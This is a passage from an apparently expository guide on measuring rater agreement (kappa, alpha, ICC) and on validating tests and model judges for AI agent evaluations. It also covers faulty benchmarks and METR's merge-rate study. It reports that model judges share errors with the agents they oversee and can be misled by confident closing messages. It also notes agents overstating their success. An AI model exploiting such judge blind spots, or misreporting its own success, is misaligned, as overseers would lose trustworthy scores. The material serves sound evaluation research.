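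The bottom three values are almost identical because A and B have similar pass rates. The values differ more when one rater is much stricter than the other. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *Kappa*, compare two tables in which two raters classify 150 uses of the word "okay" as accepting a proposal or only acknowledging it. The raters agree on 125 uses in both tables. In the first table, all 25 disagreements go in the same direction, and in the second they split 15 to 10. Pi is 0.663 for both tables. Kappa is higher for the first table (0.672) than for the second (0.664), even though the raters in the first table differ more in how often they use each label.

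Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider it a fundamental flaw that a systematic difference between raters can raise kappa. They argue that such a difference is evidence that the labels are unreliable, and they conclude that kappa is unsuitable for measuring the reliability of data.

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, defend kappa for a different purpose. They imagine an investor who consults two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to say "buy" and a pessimist who tends to say "sell". The two will often disagree, so their advice is hard to reproduce, and pi reflects this. But when both say "buy", the investor has more reason to trust them than if they were equally optimistic. By the same reasoning, a pass from a lenient rater and a strict one is better evidence of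 success than a pass from two lenient raters.

An evaluator who wants to know whether other people would reproduce the labels should use pi or alpha, while kappa describes the particular pair of raters who assigned them. The choice seldom changes the result much. In an annotation study with 18 people, Artstein and Poesio compared alpha with a version that used each person's own label rates, and the values never differed beyond the third decimal place.

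### Ordered scores, larger groups and missing ratings

Many evaluations don't fit a two-by-two table. The table below extends a guide from Stanford AIMS Lab with a row for numerical scores.

| Statistic | Raters | Type of score | Allows missing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 2 | Unordered labels | No |
| Weighted kappa | 2 | Ordered levels | No |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any number | Unordered labels | No |
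| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number | Any | Yes |
| Intraclass correlation | Any number | Numbers | Depends on the method |

When a rubric has ordered levels, such as "failed", "partly completed" and "completed", ordinary kappa treats a disagreement of one level as just as serious as a disagreement of two. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version in which the researcher decides how serious each kind of disagreement is.

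Suppose two raters each label 30 of 100 runs as failed, 30 as partly completed and 40 as completed. They agree on 70 runs, differ by one level on 28 and by two levels on 2. Chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.34, so ordinary kappa is (0.70 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.55.

Weighted kappa here counts a one-level difference as half a disagreement and a two-level difference as a full one. With these weights, the raters have 28 × 0.5 + 2 = 16 disagreements. If each rater's labels were independent of the run, they would differ by one level on 42 runs and by two levels on 24, giving 42 × 0.5 + 24 = 45 disagreements. Weighted kappa is 1 − 16/45 = 0.64.

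Researchers often square the distances instead, so a one-level difference counts as only a quarter of a disagreement. That gives 1 − 9/34.5 = 0.74. The same verdicts can produce 0.55, 0.64 or 0.74, so a reader can't compare two studies' weighted kappas without knowing which weights each study used.

**Fleiss' kappa**, which Joseph Fleiss published in 1971, handles more than two raters and is based on the agreement between every pair of raters on each run. If two of three raters pass a run and the third fails it, only one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that run is 1/3. If three raters are unanimous on 70 of 100 runs and split on the other 30, observed agreement is 0.70 + 0.30 × 1/3 = 0.80. If 60% of all their labels are passes, chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and Fleiss' kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58.

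Fleiss' kappa is misleadingly named, because it pools all raters' labels to estimate chance agreement, as Scott's pi does. Artstein and Poesio report that many papers claiming to extend Cohen's kappa to larger groups actually used Fleiss' statistic. A practical advantage of pooling is that the calculation ignores who gave which label, so different people can rate different runs, as long as every run gets the same number of ratings.

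**Krippendorff's alpha.** In large rating projects, some raters drop out or skip items. Alpha can use whatever ratings remain because it works from pairs of labels given to the same item:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, label ten items as 0 or 1. They disagree on four, so observed disagreement is 0.4. Their 20 labels include 14 zeros and 6 ones, so two labels drawn at random will differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095. Meg and Owen agree on 60% of the items, only slightly more than the 56% expected by chance.

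Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated even when some ratings are missing. It uses the pairs of ratings available for each item and leaves out items with only one rating. Researchers can also choose how to measure the distance between two labels, so alpha works for unordered labels, ranks and numbers. Hayes and Krippendorff describe five observers who judged how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate's chances, on a four-point scale from "sure loser" to "likely winner". About a fifth of the possible ratings were missing. Alpha was 0.48 when the four points were treated as unrelated labels and 0.76 when they were treated as ranks, because most disagreements were only one rank apart.

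Researchers can choose how Krippendorff's alpha measures the distance between ratings, which makes alpha harder to interpret when no measure is the obvious choice. Artstein and Poesio warn that different distance measures can give different values for the same ratings.

**Intraclass correlation.** For numerical scores, such as marks out of ten, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It has no chance agreement. Instead, it compares the real differences between runs with the error in their scores:

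ICC = variance between runs / (variance between runs + variance within runs)

The variance within runs measures how much raters differ when they score the same run. If rater A gives three runs 2, 5 and 8, and rater B gives them 4, 7 and 10, the ordinary correlation between their scores is 1, although B always marks two points higher. The two scores for each run have a variance of 2. The average scores of the three runs are 3, 6 and 9, which have a variance of 9. Rating error accounts for 1 of that 9, which is half the within-run variance because each average combines two scores. The remaining 8 comes from real differences between runs, so the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8.

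This is the simplest version, which counts B's generosity as error. Other versions ignore constant differences between raters and would give A and B a perfect score of 1. The simplest version is better if runs must reach a fixed score to pass, while the others may be enough if the evaluator only wants to rank the runs.

An ICC also depends on how much the runs differ in quality. If A had given 4, 5 and 6 and B had given 6, 7 and 8, the raters would still differ by two points on every run. But the variance of the runs' average scores would be only 1, which rating error alone could explain, and the ICC would be 0.

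Researchers also use the ICC to measure the consistency of agents. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, had agents attempt each question 64 times, so that repeated attempts took the place of raters. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, GPT-4o with web search had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.30, while GPT-5 with web search had an accuracy of 44.2% and an ICC of 0.63. The ICC here measures how much of the variation in results came from differences between questions rather than between attempts at the same question. It doesn't measure agreement between raters, but a model judge marked every answer, so inconsistent marking would have made the agents look less consistent.

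### Agreement with others and with oneself

A person who scores the same run twice may give it two different scores. Kappa can also measure that person's consistency if we treat the first and second scores as coming from two raters. This consistency is separate from agreement between raters, because a rater who always applies an unusual reading of the rubric will be consistent but still disagree with everyone else.

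Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, measured both. They studied ChatInvent, an agent that helps chemists at the drug company AstraZeneca design molecules and plan how to make them. Five experts in AI for chemistry scored its answers to 30 questions on four qualities:

- completeness, meaning how much of the required information the answer contained
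- relevancy, meaning how much of the answer was to the point
- structural clarity, which covered only the presentation
- scope adherence, meaning whether the agent kept to its intended role and used its abilities appropriately

Each expert scored five of the 30 questions twice and gave exactly the same score 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. Between different experts, the average weighted kappa was 0.59. Fleiss' kappa was lower, at 0.54, but it counts near misses as full disagreements, so 0.69 is better compared with 0.59.

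Subtracting each figure from 1 gives the disagreement as a share of what chance would produce. It was 31% when the same expert scored an answer twice and 41% when two experts scored the same answer. At face value, much of the disagreement between experts came from inconsistency in each expert's own scoring, and using one person instead of all five would not have removed it. But the figure for self-consistency comes from only five repeated questions, and experts who recognised a repeated answer may have remembered their earlier score, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

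Agreement varied widely among the four qualities. Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for the other three. The average of the four is about 0.3, much lower than the overall 0.54. Granqvist and colleagues calculated the overall value from a single list of all the scores. If every expert gives high marks for clarity and lower marks for completeness, a combined list counts that shared pattern as agreement, even if the experts can't agree on which answers are clearer. The values for clarity and relevancy are also low partly because few answers got poor marks.

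The experts had the most trouble with scope adherence. One marked a single answer as "below target" and another marked 13 of the 30, which suggests that they understood the rubric differently. Weighted kappa is also a poor fit for this quality, as the researchers acknowledge, because the labels were "below target", "on target" and "above target", and the two extremes are opposite kinds of failure rather than the ends of a scale from bad to good.

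The researchers then had four models judge the same answers three times each. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were highly consistent across their three attempts, with overall Fleiss' kappas of 0.92 and 0.91, while GPT-5's was 0.76. Gemini's scores also matched the experts' majority vote best overall, and more closely than the experts matched one another. That comparison favours the model, because a majority vote cancels out some of the experts' errors.

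Gemini's scores were consistent but biased. Its completeness score differed from the experts' majority vote on seven answers and was stricter every time. On four of those answers, Gemini withheld full marks because a table lacked a column mentioned in the marking instructions.

### The standard error of kappa

A kappa from 100 runs is an estimate, and another 100 runs would give a slightly different value. The standard error measures how much it would typically vary. For two raters, Cohen's original formula is:

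standard error = √[observed × (1 − observed) / (*N* × (1 − chance)²)]

Here *N* is the number of runs. Without the chance term, this is the usual standard error of a percentage. Dividing by 1 − chance converts it to kappa's scale. For the 100-run table:

standard error = √[0.75 × 0.25 / (100 × 0.47²)] ≈ 0.092

An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.29 to 0.65. Even with 100 runs, the raters' true agreement could plausibly be only modestly better than chance, or high enough to avoid nearly two thirds of the disagreements expected by chance. Quadrupling the number of runs would halve the width of the interval.

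The formula is only an approximation, because it treats chance agreement as known when it is estimated from the same runs. In *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969) showed that the assumptions behind Cohen's earlier formula contradict each other, and published a replacement. In their example with 200 cases, the old formula overstated the variance (the square of the standard error) by about a third. For the 100-run table, the two formulas give nearly the same standard error, 0.092 and 0.091. The old one is good enough for a quick check by hand, and it usually overstates the uncertainty rather than understating it.

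Both formulas assume that the runs are independent and that there are enough of them. If the 100 runs are five attempts at each of 20 tasks, the raters may disagree about the same difficult task five times, and the true uncertainty will be larger than the formulas estimate. Cicchetti and Fleiss found in simulations that weighted kappa with the revised standard error needs between 20 and 100 cases, depending on how many levels the scale has.

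Hayes and Krippendorff recommend estimating the uncertainty in alpha by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of random samples from the existing pairs of ratings, with repetition allowed, and recalculating alpha for each. In their newspaper example, where alpha was 0.76, the middle 95% of the results lay between 0.71 and 0.81. The method also estimates the probability that the true alpha is below a chosen standard, which in this example was 95% for a standard of 0.80 and about 1% for a standard of 0.70.

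Some papers report only that their kappa is significantly greater than zero. Cohen called this trivial in 1960, since researchers usually expect their raters to agree much more often than chance. With enough runs, even a kappa of 0.1 will be statistically significant. A confidence interval is more useful because it shows how low the true value could plausibly be.

### Labels and thresholds

In 1977, the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed verbal labels for kappa, which researchers still use.

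| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

For example, *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) uses them to describe how well a model's labels for child welfare records match those of expert reviewers. Granqvist and colleagues also call their experts' agreement on completeness "substantial".

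The boundaries between the labels, such as 0.60, are conventions with no mathematical basis. The labels also don't reflect uncertainty. Agreement in the 100-run table is "moderate", but its confidence interval runs from "fair" to "substantial".

Other fields use stricter standards. Carletta's 1996 paper brought kappa to the attention of computational linguists, who were building collections of text labeled by people. It showed that four groups of researchers had measured agreement in four incompatible ways. One group had counted how often people agreed with the majority of seven raters, which can't give a result below 50%. Carletta proposed kappa as a common measure, along with a rule from content analysis that values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. According to Artstein and Poesio, kappa soon became the standard in computational linguistics,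 although the field adopted Fleiss' version.

A kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" by one convention but too low for even a tentative conclusion by another, which sets the limit at 0.67. The stricter convention has no firmer basis than the verbal labels. Krippendorff proposed the 0.67 limit very cautiously, and later described even 0.8 as "a pretty low standard". Artstein and Poesio write that deciding what level is adequate for a given purpose is "still little more than a black art".

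Carletta also repeats Krippendorff's caveat that the acceptable level of agreement depends entirely on how people intend to use the labels. A developer who reads failed runs for ideas can work with raters who often disagree, because a wrong label wastes only a few minutes. Someone looking for a relationship between two sets of ratings needs higher agreement, since Krippendorff found that such relationships often can't be detected when both sets have a kappa below 0.7.

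## The case for tests and other models as independent scorers

Both raters in an agreement study can be automated. An evaluator can write a program that checks the result of every run, or have a model from another company judge the work, and involve people only in setting up the system.

A programmer who finalises a test before the run decides what counts as success, and nothing the agent writes in its closing message can change the result. A judge from another model family had no part in the work and has no answer of its own to favour. Both are also cheap enough to use on every run. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), for example, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judge models in five weeks. An evaluator who improves a rubric can rescore every earlier run with it, and anyone who doubts a published score can run the same test again.

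### What tests check

For a task that changes records, the usual test checks the final state. In the online shop, a script would look up the order's status and confirm that the refund is for the right amount and that no other order has changed.

Software tasks use unit tests, which run part of the code and compare its output with the expected output. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source projects, gives the agent a problem that the project's developers have already fixed, along with the code from before the fix. When the agent finishes, the benchmark runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some check the requested change, and others check that the rest of the software still works. The agent's code has to pass all of them.

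A test covers only what its author thought to check, and it can be too strict as well as too lenient. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) was an early comparison of automatic scorers with experts, who labelled more than 1,300 runs by web agents for success, side effects and needlessly repeated actions. Fixed rules rejected many runs that the experts accepted, which made some agents look worse than they were. The researchers also tested 12 model judges and found that a judge given a simpler representation of the run could agree with the experts more closely than earlier methods had.

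*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) notes that scripts that compare the end state of a task with a correct one can't evaluate an open-ended report, a slide deck or a reasonable choice between two layouts.

### Code that passes its tests but would not be merged

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that anyone would want the work. In March 2026, METR published an experiment with four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts. Two worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Five models wrote them, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

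METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change. It also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, or accepted into their code. Maintainers decided whether to merge each change, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the change was to being acceptable. The blinding was imperfect, because a maintainer might recognise a human change from years before.

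The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, or about 32 of the 47, so an agent whose work was as good as the merged human work could expect them to accept only 68% of it. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because METR treated the pass rate of the human changes as 100%.

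After the adjustment, merge rates were on average 24 points below the pass rates from the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points, down from a gap of 35 points before it. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged about 23% before the adjustment and 33% after it. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. That seems fair, since the maintainers' review of the 31 failed changes revealed only one task out of 27 where the tests had rejected valid work.

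The adjustment assumes that the maintainers wrongly reject 32% of good changes and never accept a bad one. If they also accepted some bad changes, the true merge rate would be lower and the gap wider. The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points.

METR's second measure makes the result more convincing. It counts a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, so the measure depends much less on the adjustment, and the gap was still 24 points without any adjustment.

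Maintainers rejected some changes because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. SWE-bench Verified wasn't designed to measure those things, so it would be unfair to fault its tests for those rejections. They rejected others because the changes broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem, and those changes should not have passed the tests.

METR notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would revise a rejected change, so the results don't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Better instructions might remove many of the faults. The study covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the maintainers worked without some of the automatic checks they normally use. METR also found that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it considers this weak evidence. The difference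 shrank to a statistically insignificant 4 points when METR included only the best model of each period. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

Defenders of automatic scoring can also cite the 68% in their favor, because the maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted. A unit test would normally have produced the same result for each of those changes both times.

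### Faulty tests

A test can return the same wrong result every time. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that Kaddour and colleagues used to measure agents' overconfidence. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents with access to the software then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. The agent-assisted review classed 200 tasks as broken, and the engineers classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445.

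Most of the fault types OpenAI found make agents look worse than they are. Some tests required a particular implementation that the instructions did not mention, and so failed working code. Some instructions left out a requirement that the hidden tests enforced, or pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. This last fault was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

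The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Tests that check too little would explain some of those passes. In other cases, the model may have guessed a missing requirement or seen the original fix in its training data.

Faulty tests may also have exaggerated the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured, but they can't account for all of it. If 30 of the 100 tasks in that experiment had faulty tests, and all 30 had rejected a correct patch, GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate would rise from 35% to 65%, still below its average estimate of 73%. Gemini 3 Pro's would rise to 52%, against an estimate of 77%, and Claude Opus 4.5's to 57%, against an estimate of 61%.

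OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. It argues that newer models make faults in benchmark tasks easier to find, because agents can inspect tests and run the software far more often than people could. A repaired test also stays repaired for every later run. Human engineers still found more broken tasks than the agents did, and more faults per task.

### Checking a model judge against people

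When no test can score the work, an evaluator can use a model judge, but has to check how accurate it is. Usually, at least two blinded people independently score a sample of the work. Their agreement shows how consistently people can apply the rubric. The evaluator then turns their scores into a reference standard by majority vote or by adjudication, which settles disagreements through discussion or a further rater. Finally, the evaluator compares the judge's scores with that standard and counts two kinds of error separately: passing work that should fail and failing work that should pass.

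*MKA* shows how well a judge can do. The benchmark, from Google DeepMind, has 200 tasks in which agents turn blueprints, medical scans, charts and other files into reports, spreadsheets or slides. Professionals wrote an average of 71 pass-or-fail criteria per task. Singh and colleagues chose OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the judge to avoid favouring Google's own models. The judge is itself an agent that opens the finished files, views the pages as images and runs code to inspect formulas, whereas AgentRewardBench's judges had to assess a record of the run. It doesn't have to redo the task, because each criterion gives the expected value.

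Three experts scored one piece of work from each of 50 tasks. The judge agreed with them on 96.2% of the verdicts, and chance agreement was 57.6%, so kappa is (0.962 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576) = 0.91. The experts agreed with one another on 99.8% of verdicts. They scored only the more important criteria, which were mostly factual, so the judge may do worse on minor points of formatting.

Compared with the experts' majority verdict, the judge passed 7.1% of the criteria that the work failed and failed 2.1% of those that the work met. These errors hardly change an average score. The work in the sample met 65.8% of the criteria, and the judge's score would be 0.658 × 0.979 + 0.342 × 0.071 = 0.668, or 66.8%. But the errors would greatly distort a measure of how often agents meet every criterion. If an agent met all 71 criteria and the judge's errors were independent, the judge would have a 0.979⁷¹,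 or about 22%, chance of passing them all. Singh and colleagues don't report how often agents met every criterion, partly because a single wrong verdict can change the result.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on more subjective criteria in *EUDAIMONIA*. Their benchmark covers replies from chatbots, not runs by agents, and checks for nine kinds of behaviour that could encourage unhealthy attachment, such as flattery or failing to say that the chatbot is an AI. Six people labelled 90 replies, with two people labelling each one. The benchmark's judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had a kappa of 0.71 with the people, who had a kappa of 0.76 with each other. The standard error of the 0.76 is about 0.07, so the study is too small to show whether the judge agrees with people any less than they agree with each other.

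A second study compared three judges on 180 new replies, and its results were less favourable. The table shows kappas for some of the criteria. Each row except the last is based on only 20 replies, so small differences mean little.

| Criterion | Between two people | Claude Opus 4.6 and people | Gemini 3.1 Pro and people | GPT-5.4 and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented personal details | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
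| Emotional expression | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Deference to the user | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Flattery | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Attempts to prolong the conversation | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| All nine criteria | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Agreement between model judges and human experts also varies widely in healthcare. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used model judges. Ten of the studies it compared reported kappa against human experts, with values from 0.59 to 0.88 and a median of 0.78. In the study with the lowest kappa, the judge and the experts agreed on 80% of items, a higher figure because it isn't corrected for chance agreement.

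One result in the review suggests that relying on a single validation study is risky. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 on concepts that the researchers had altered. Evaluators need a judge mainly to catch work that looks right but isn't, and agreement on ordinary items may be a poor measure of that ability. Measured agreement also depends on the reference standard. In another study, the same judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

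Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, studied chatbots' replies to messages based on real cases of psychosis. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped develop seven yes-or-no criteria, and two people applied them to 64 replies. The two agreed with a kappa of 0.80 and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the resulting labels with a kappa of 0.75, a Qwen model with 0.68 and Kimi K2 with 0.56. A majority vote of the three models reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. The vote's kappa was 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's delusion. The two people had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so the study can't show how closely the models would match a psychiatrist.

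### Why judges do well on some criteria

Judges do best when the criterion contains the answer. The judge in *MKA* checks whether a spreadsheet cell holds a stated value. Whether a reply suggests professional help is nearly as easy to check. It is harder to judge whether a reply embellishes a delusion or praises the user excessively, because these are matters of degree and the judge has to set the threshold.

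Results from Norman and colleagues, who tested the same 21 judges on both kinds of question, support this. On JudgeBench, where judges pick which of two answers is objectively correct, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88 and GPT-4o, a much older model, had 0.31. On MT-Bench, where judges pick which of two chatbot conversations people preferred, their kappas were 0.49 and 0.45. Stronger judges are therefore far better at recognising correct answers, but only slightly better at matching people's preferences.

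People don't agree very well on preferences either. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.48 between human raters on part of MT-Bench. A judge can hardly be expected to do much better, and a kappa of 0.49 there may be due more to the question than to the judge.

The choice of statistic also affects how good these judges look. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48, and attribute the difference to chance agreement. But they also describe the benchmark's three labels as balanced, and 85% agreement on three equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.78. Their percentage leaves out comparisons that people called a tie. If the kappa includes them, that could explain much of the drop.

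Disagreement between people can't explain every weak result. In *EUDAIMONIA*, people agreed closely on which replies tried to prolong the conversation, but GPT-5.4 hardly agreed with them at all. Across the whole benchmark, it flagged 79% of replies for this, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.6. The labellers belonged to the research group, and the researchers had revised the rubric until Opus's verdicts matched their own reading of it. GPT-5.4 had only the rubric's wording, and a judge that reads a rubric literally will not agree with raters who agree with one another because they share an unwritten understanding of it.

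Despite these differences, the three judges ranked the models in almost the same order. Across nearly 90,000 verdicts on identical replies, the rank correlation between each pair of judges was at least 0.96. But GPT-5.4 was stricter than Opus towards every model, by between 2 and 13 points. Someone choosing between chatbots could have used any of the three judges, but the choice of judge could change whether a chatbot was found to misbehave in fewer than 20% of cases. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 19.5% according to Opus and 26.0% according to GPT-5.4.

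A judge can score incorrectly even when its criterion contains the answer. Some of Advani's judges had a list of the expected actions but struggled to tell false successes from real ones, partly because confident closing language misled them. Those judges were older models and could read only the trajectory, whereas the judge in *MKA* could open the finished files.

### The same judge on the same work

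A language model normally chooses its words with some randomness, so a model acting as a judge can give the same work two different verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three open-weight models judge the same items three times with identical instructions. On MT-Bench, the most consistent of them, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. When the models judged whether summaries of news articles were factually consistent with the articles, alpha between the three rounds was 0.79 for Qwen3-32B and 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B.

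The obvious remedy is to switch off the randomness. Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that this makes judges less accurate, but on the summaries accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than it usually varies between rounds. Taking a majority vote of three rounds worked better, raising accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points, though it triples the cost.

Random variation matters most when the models being compared have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini score the same samples ten times. The uncertainty in its average scores was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the gap between models ranked next to each other.

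A judge can be more consistent than another and still be less accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two small models as judges, each of which scored every response three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores on 97.3% of items and Qwen2.5-7B on 92.3%, but LLaMA's scores matched human ratings less well. On mathematics, LLaMA's correlation with human ratings was 0.03, compared with 0.51 for Qwen.

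Some of this steadiness comes from position bias. Norman and colleagues showed their judges each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first answer about half the time. Qwen 3 8B was 19 points from an even split and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points from it, yet both scored above 0.95 for consistency across repeated judgments. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a point of an even split. Repeating the comparisons in the same order would not have revealed this bias.

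### The same mistake by two models

Using a judge from another family helps only if the judge makes different mistakes from the agent, and two studies suggest that models increasingly make the same ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that judges favour other models similar to themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to share errors if they came from the same developer or were both accurate. Some of the overlap may come from the questions, because any capable model that gets a question wrong can be more likely to choose one particular wrong answer than the others.

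Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much a different family is worth. They had models judge whether fixed claims were true, and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, then:

shared errors = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

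The first part is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from making the same kinds of mistake. Across 15 open-weight models from five families, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. These figures come from simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity, but errors in the models' written verdicts were about as correlated.

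Suppose that two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will then accept 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, so that the correlation falls to 0.26, lowers that share to 8.2%. Replacing it instead with a model from the same family that accepts only 10% of false claims lowers the share to 6.3%, even if the correlation stays at 0.36. A more accurate judge can therefore reduce shared errors more than a judge from another family.

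The measured benefit of changing model families was even smaller. With one type of classifier, models from the same family shared errors on 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With another type, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an evaluator would learn much more from testing a particular pair than from checking which companies made the models. These models all judged ready-made claims. The overlap may be larger when one model judges another's work, since the work will contain the errors that its author failed to notice.

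Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli (2026), who found that a panel of nine leading judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

They also propose a way to find some shared errors without human labels. An evaluator gives both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same error. In the online shop, the claims could be that the agent cancelled the order and that it did not. This check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts, after a correction for their general tendency to say yes. In the rest, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which an evaluator can't distinguish from two correct verdicts without already knowing the answer.

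## The case for independent human raters

An evaluator can check the online shop's database to see whether an agent cancelled an order correctly. No database records whether a floor plan suits the client or whether a research paper is good enough for a leading conference. For open-ended work like this, success means a competent client, colleague or expert would accept the result.

The verdicts of such people are then the standard, and an automatic score is a prediction of them that someone has to check at some point. Google DeepMind knew how accurate its judge in *MKA* was because three experts had scored the same work, and METR learned from maintainers how much test-passing code was unacceptable. A second model can check the first, but it also needs to be checked.

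The argument has limits. A database query is a better way to check whether a refund went through than anyone's opinion. Human ratings can serve as a standard only if the evaluator collects them carefully. A client may accept a building plan with a hidden structural fault, so raters have to be competent as well as satisfied. Experts also disagree, so one expert's verdict is weak evidence of what experts in general would accept.

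### A rating protocol

Suppose the shop wants to know how well its agent answers complaints that its policies don't cover, and has 200 of the agent's replies. A sound protocol has eight steps, and each guards against a different error.

1. Write the rubric before anyone reads the replies. Someone who writes it afterwards may choose criteria that suit the replies they already like.
2. Pilot the rubric on a few other replies. Raters may turn out to disagree about whether a discount voucher counts as a remedy, and the shop can then settle the point. The pilot replies stay out of the final results, because the raters have already discussed them.
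3. Recruit raters who know the work and have nothing to gain. Experienced customer-service staff from another company will notice faults that a novice would miss, and they have no reason to be lenient if their pay doesn't depend on their verdicts.
4. Hide who wrote each reply, and mix in some written by human staff. Raters then can't favour or punish the agent for being an AI. The human replies also reveal how strict the raters are, as they did when METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes.
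5. Have at least two people rate every reply separately. With only one rater, nobody can tell a slip from a sound verdict, and raters who work together may defer to the more confident one.
6. Calculate agreement before the raters discuss anything. Discussion makes their labels more alike, whether or not it makes them more accurate.
7. Adjudicate the disagreements, so that one rater's slip doesn't decide the final label.
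8. Publish the original labels as well as the settled ones. Otherwise a disputed reply looks as certain as an obvious one.

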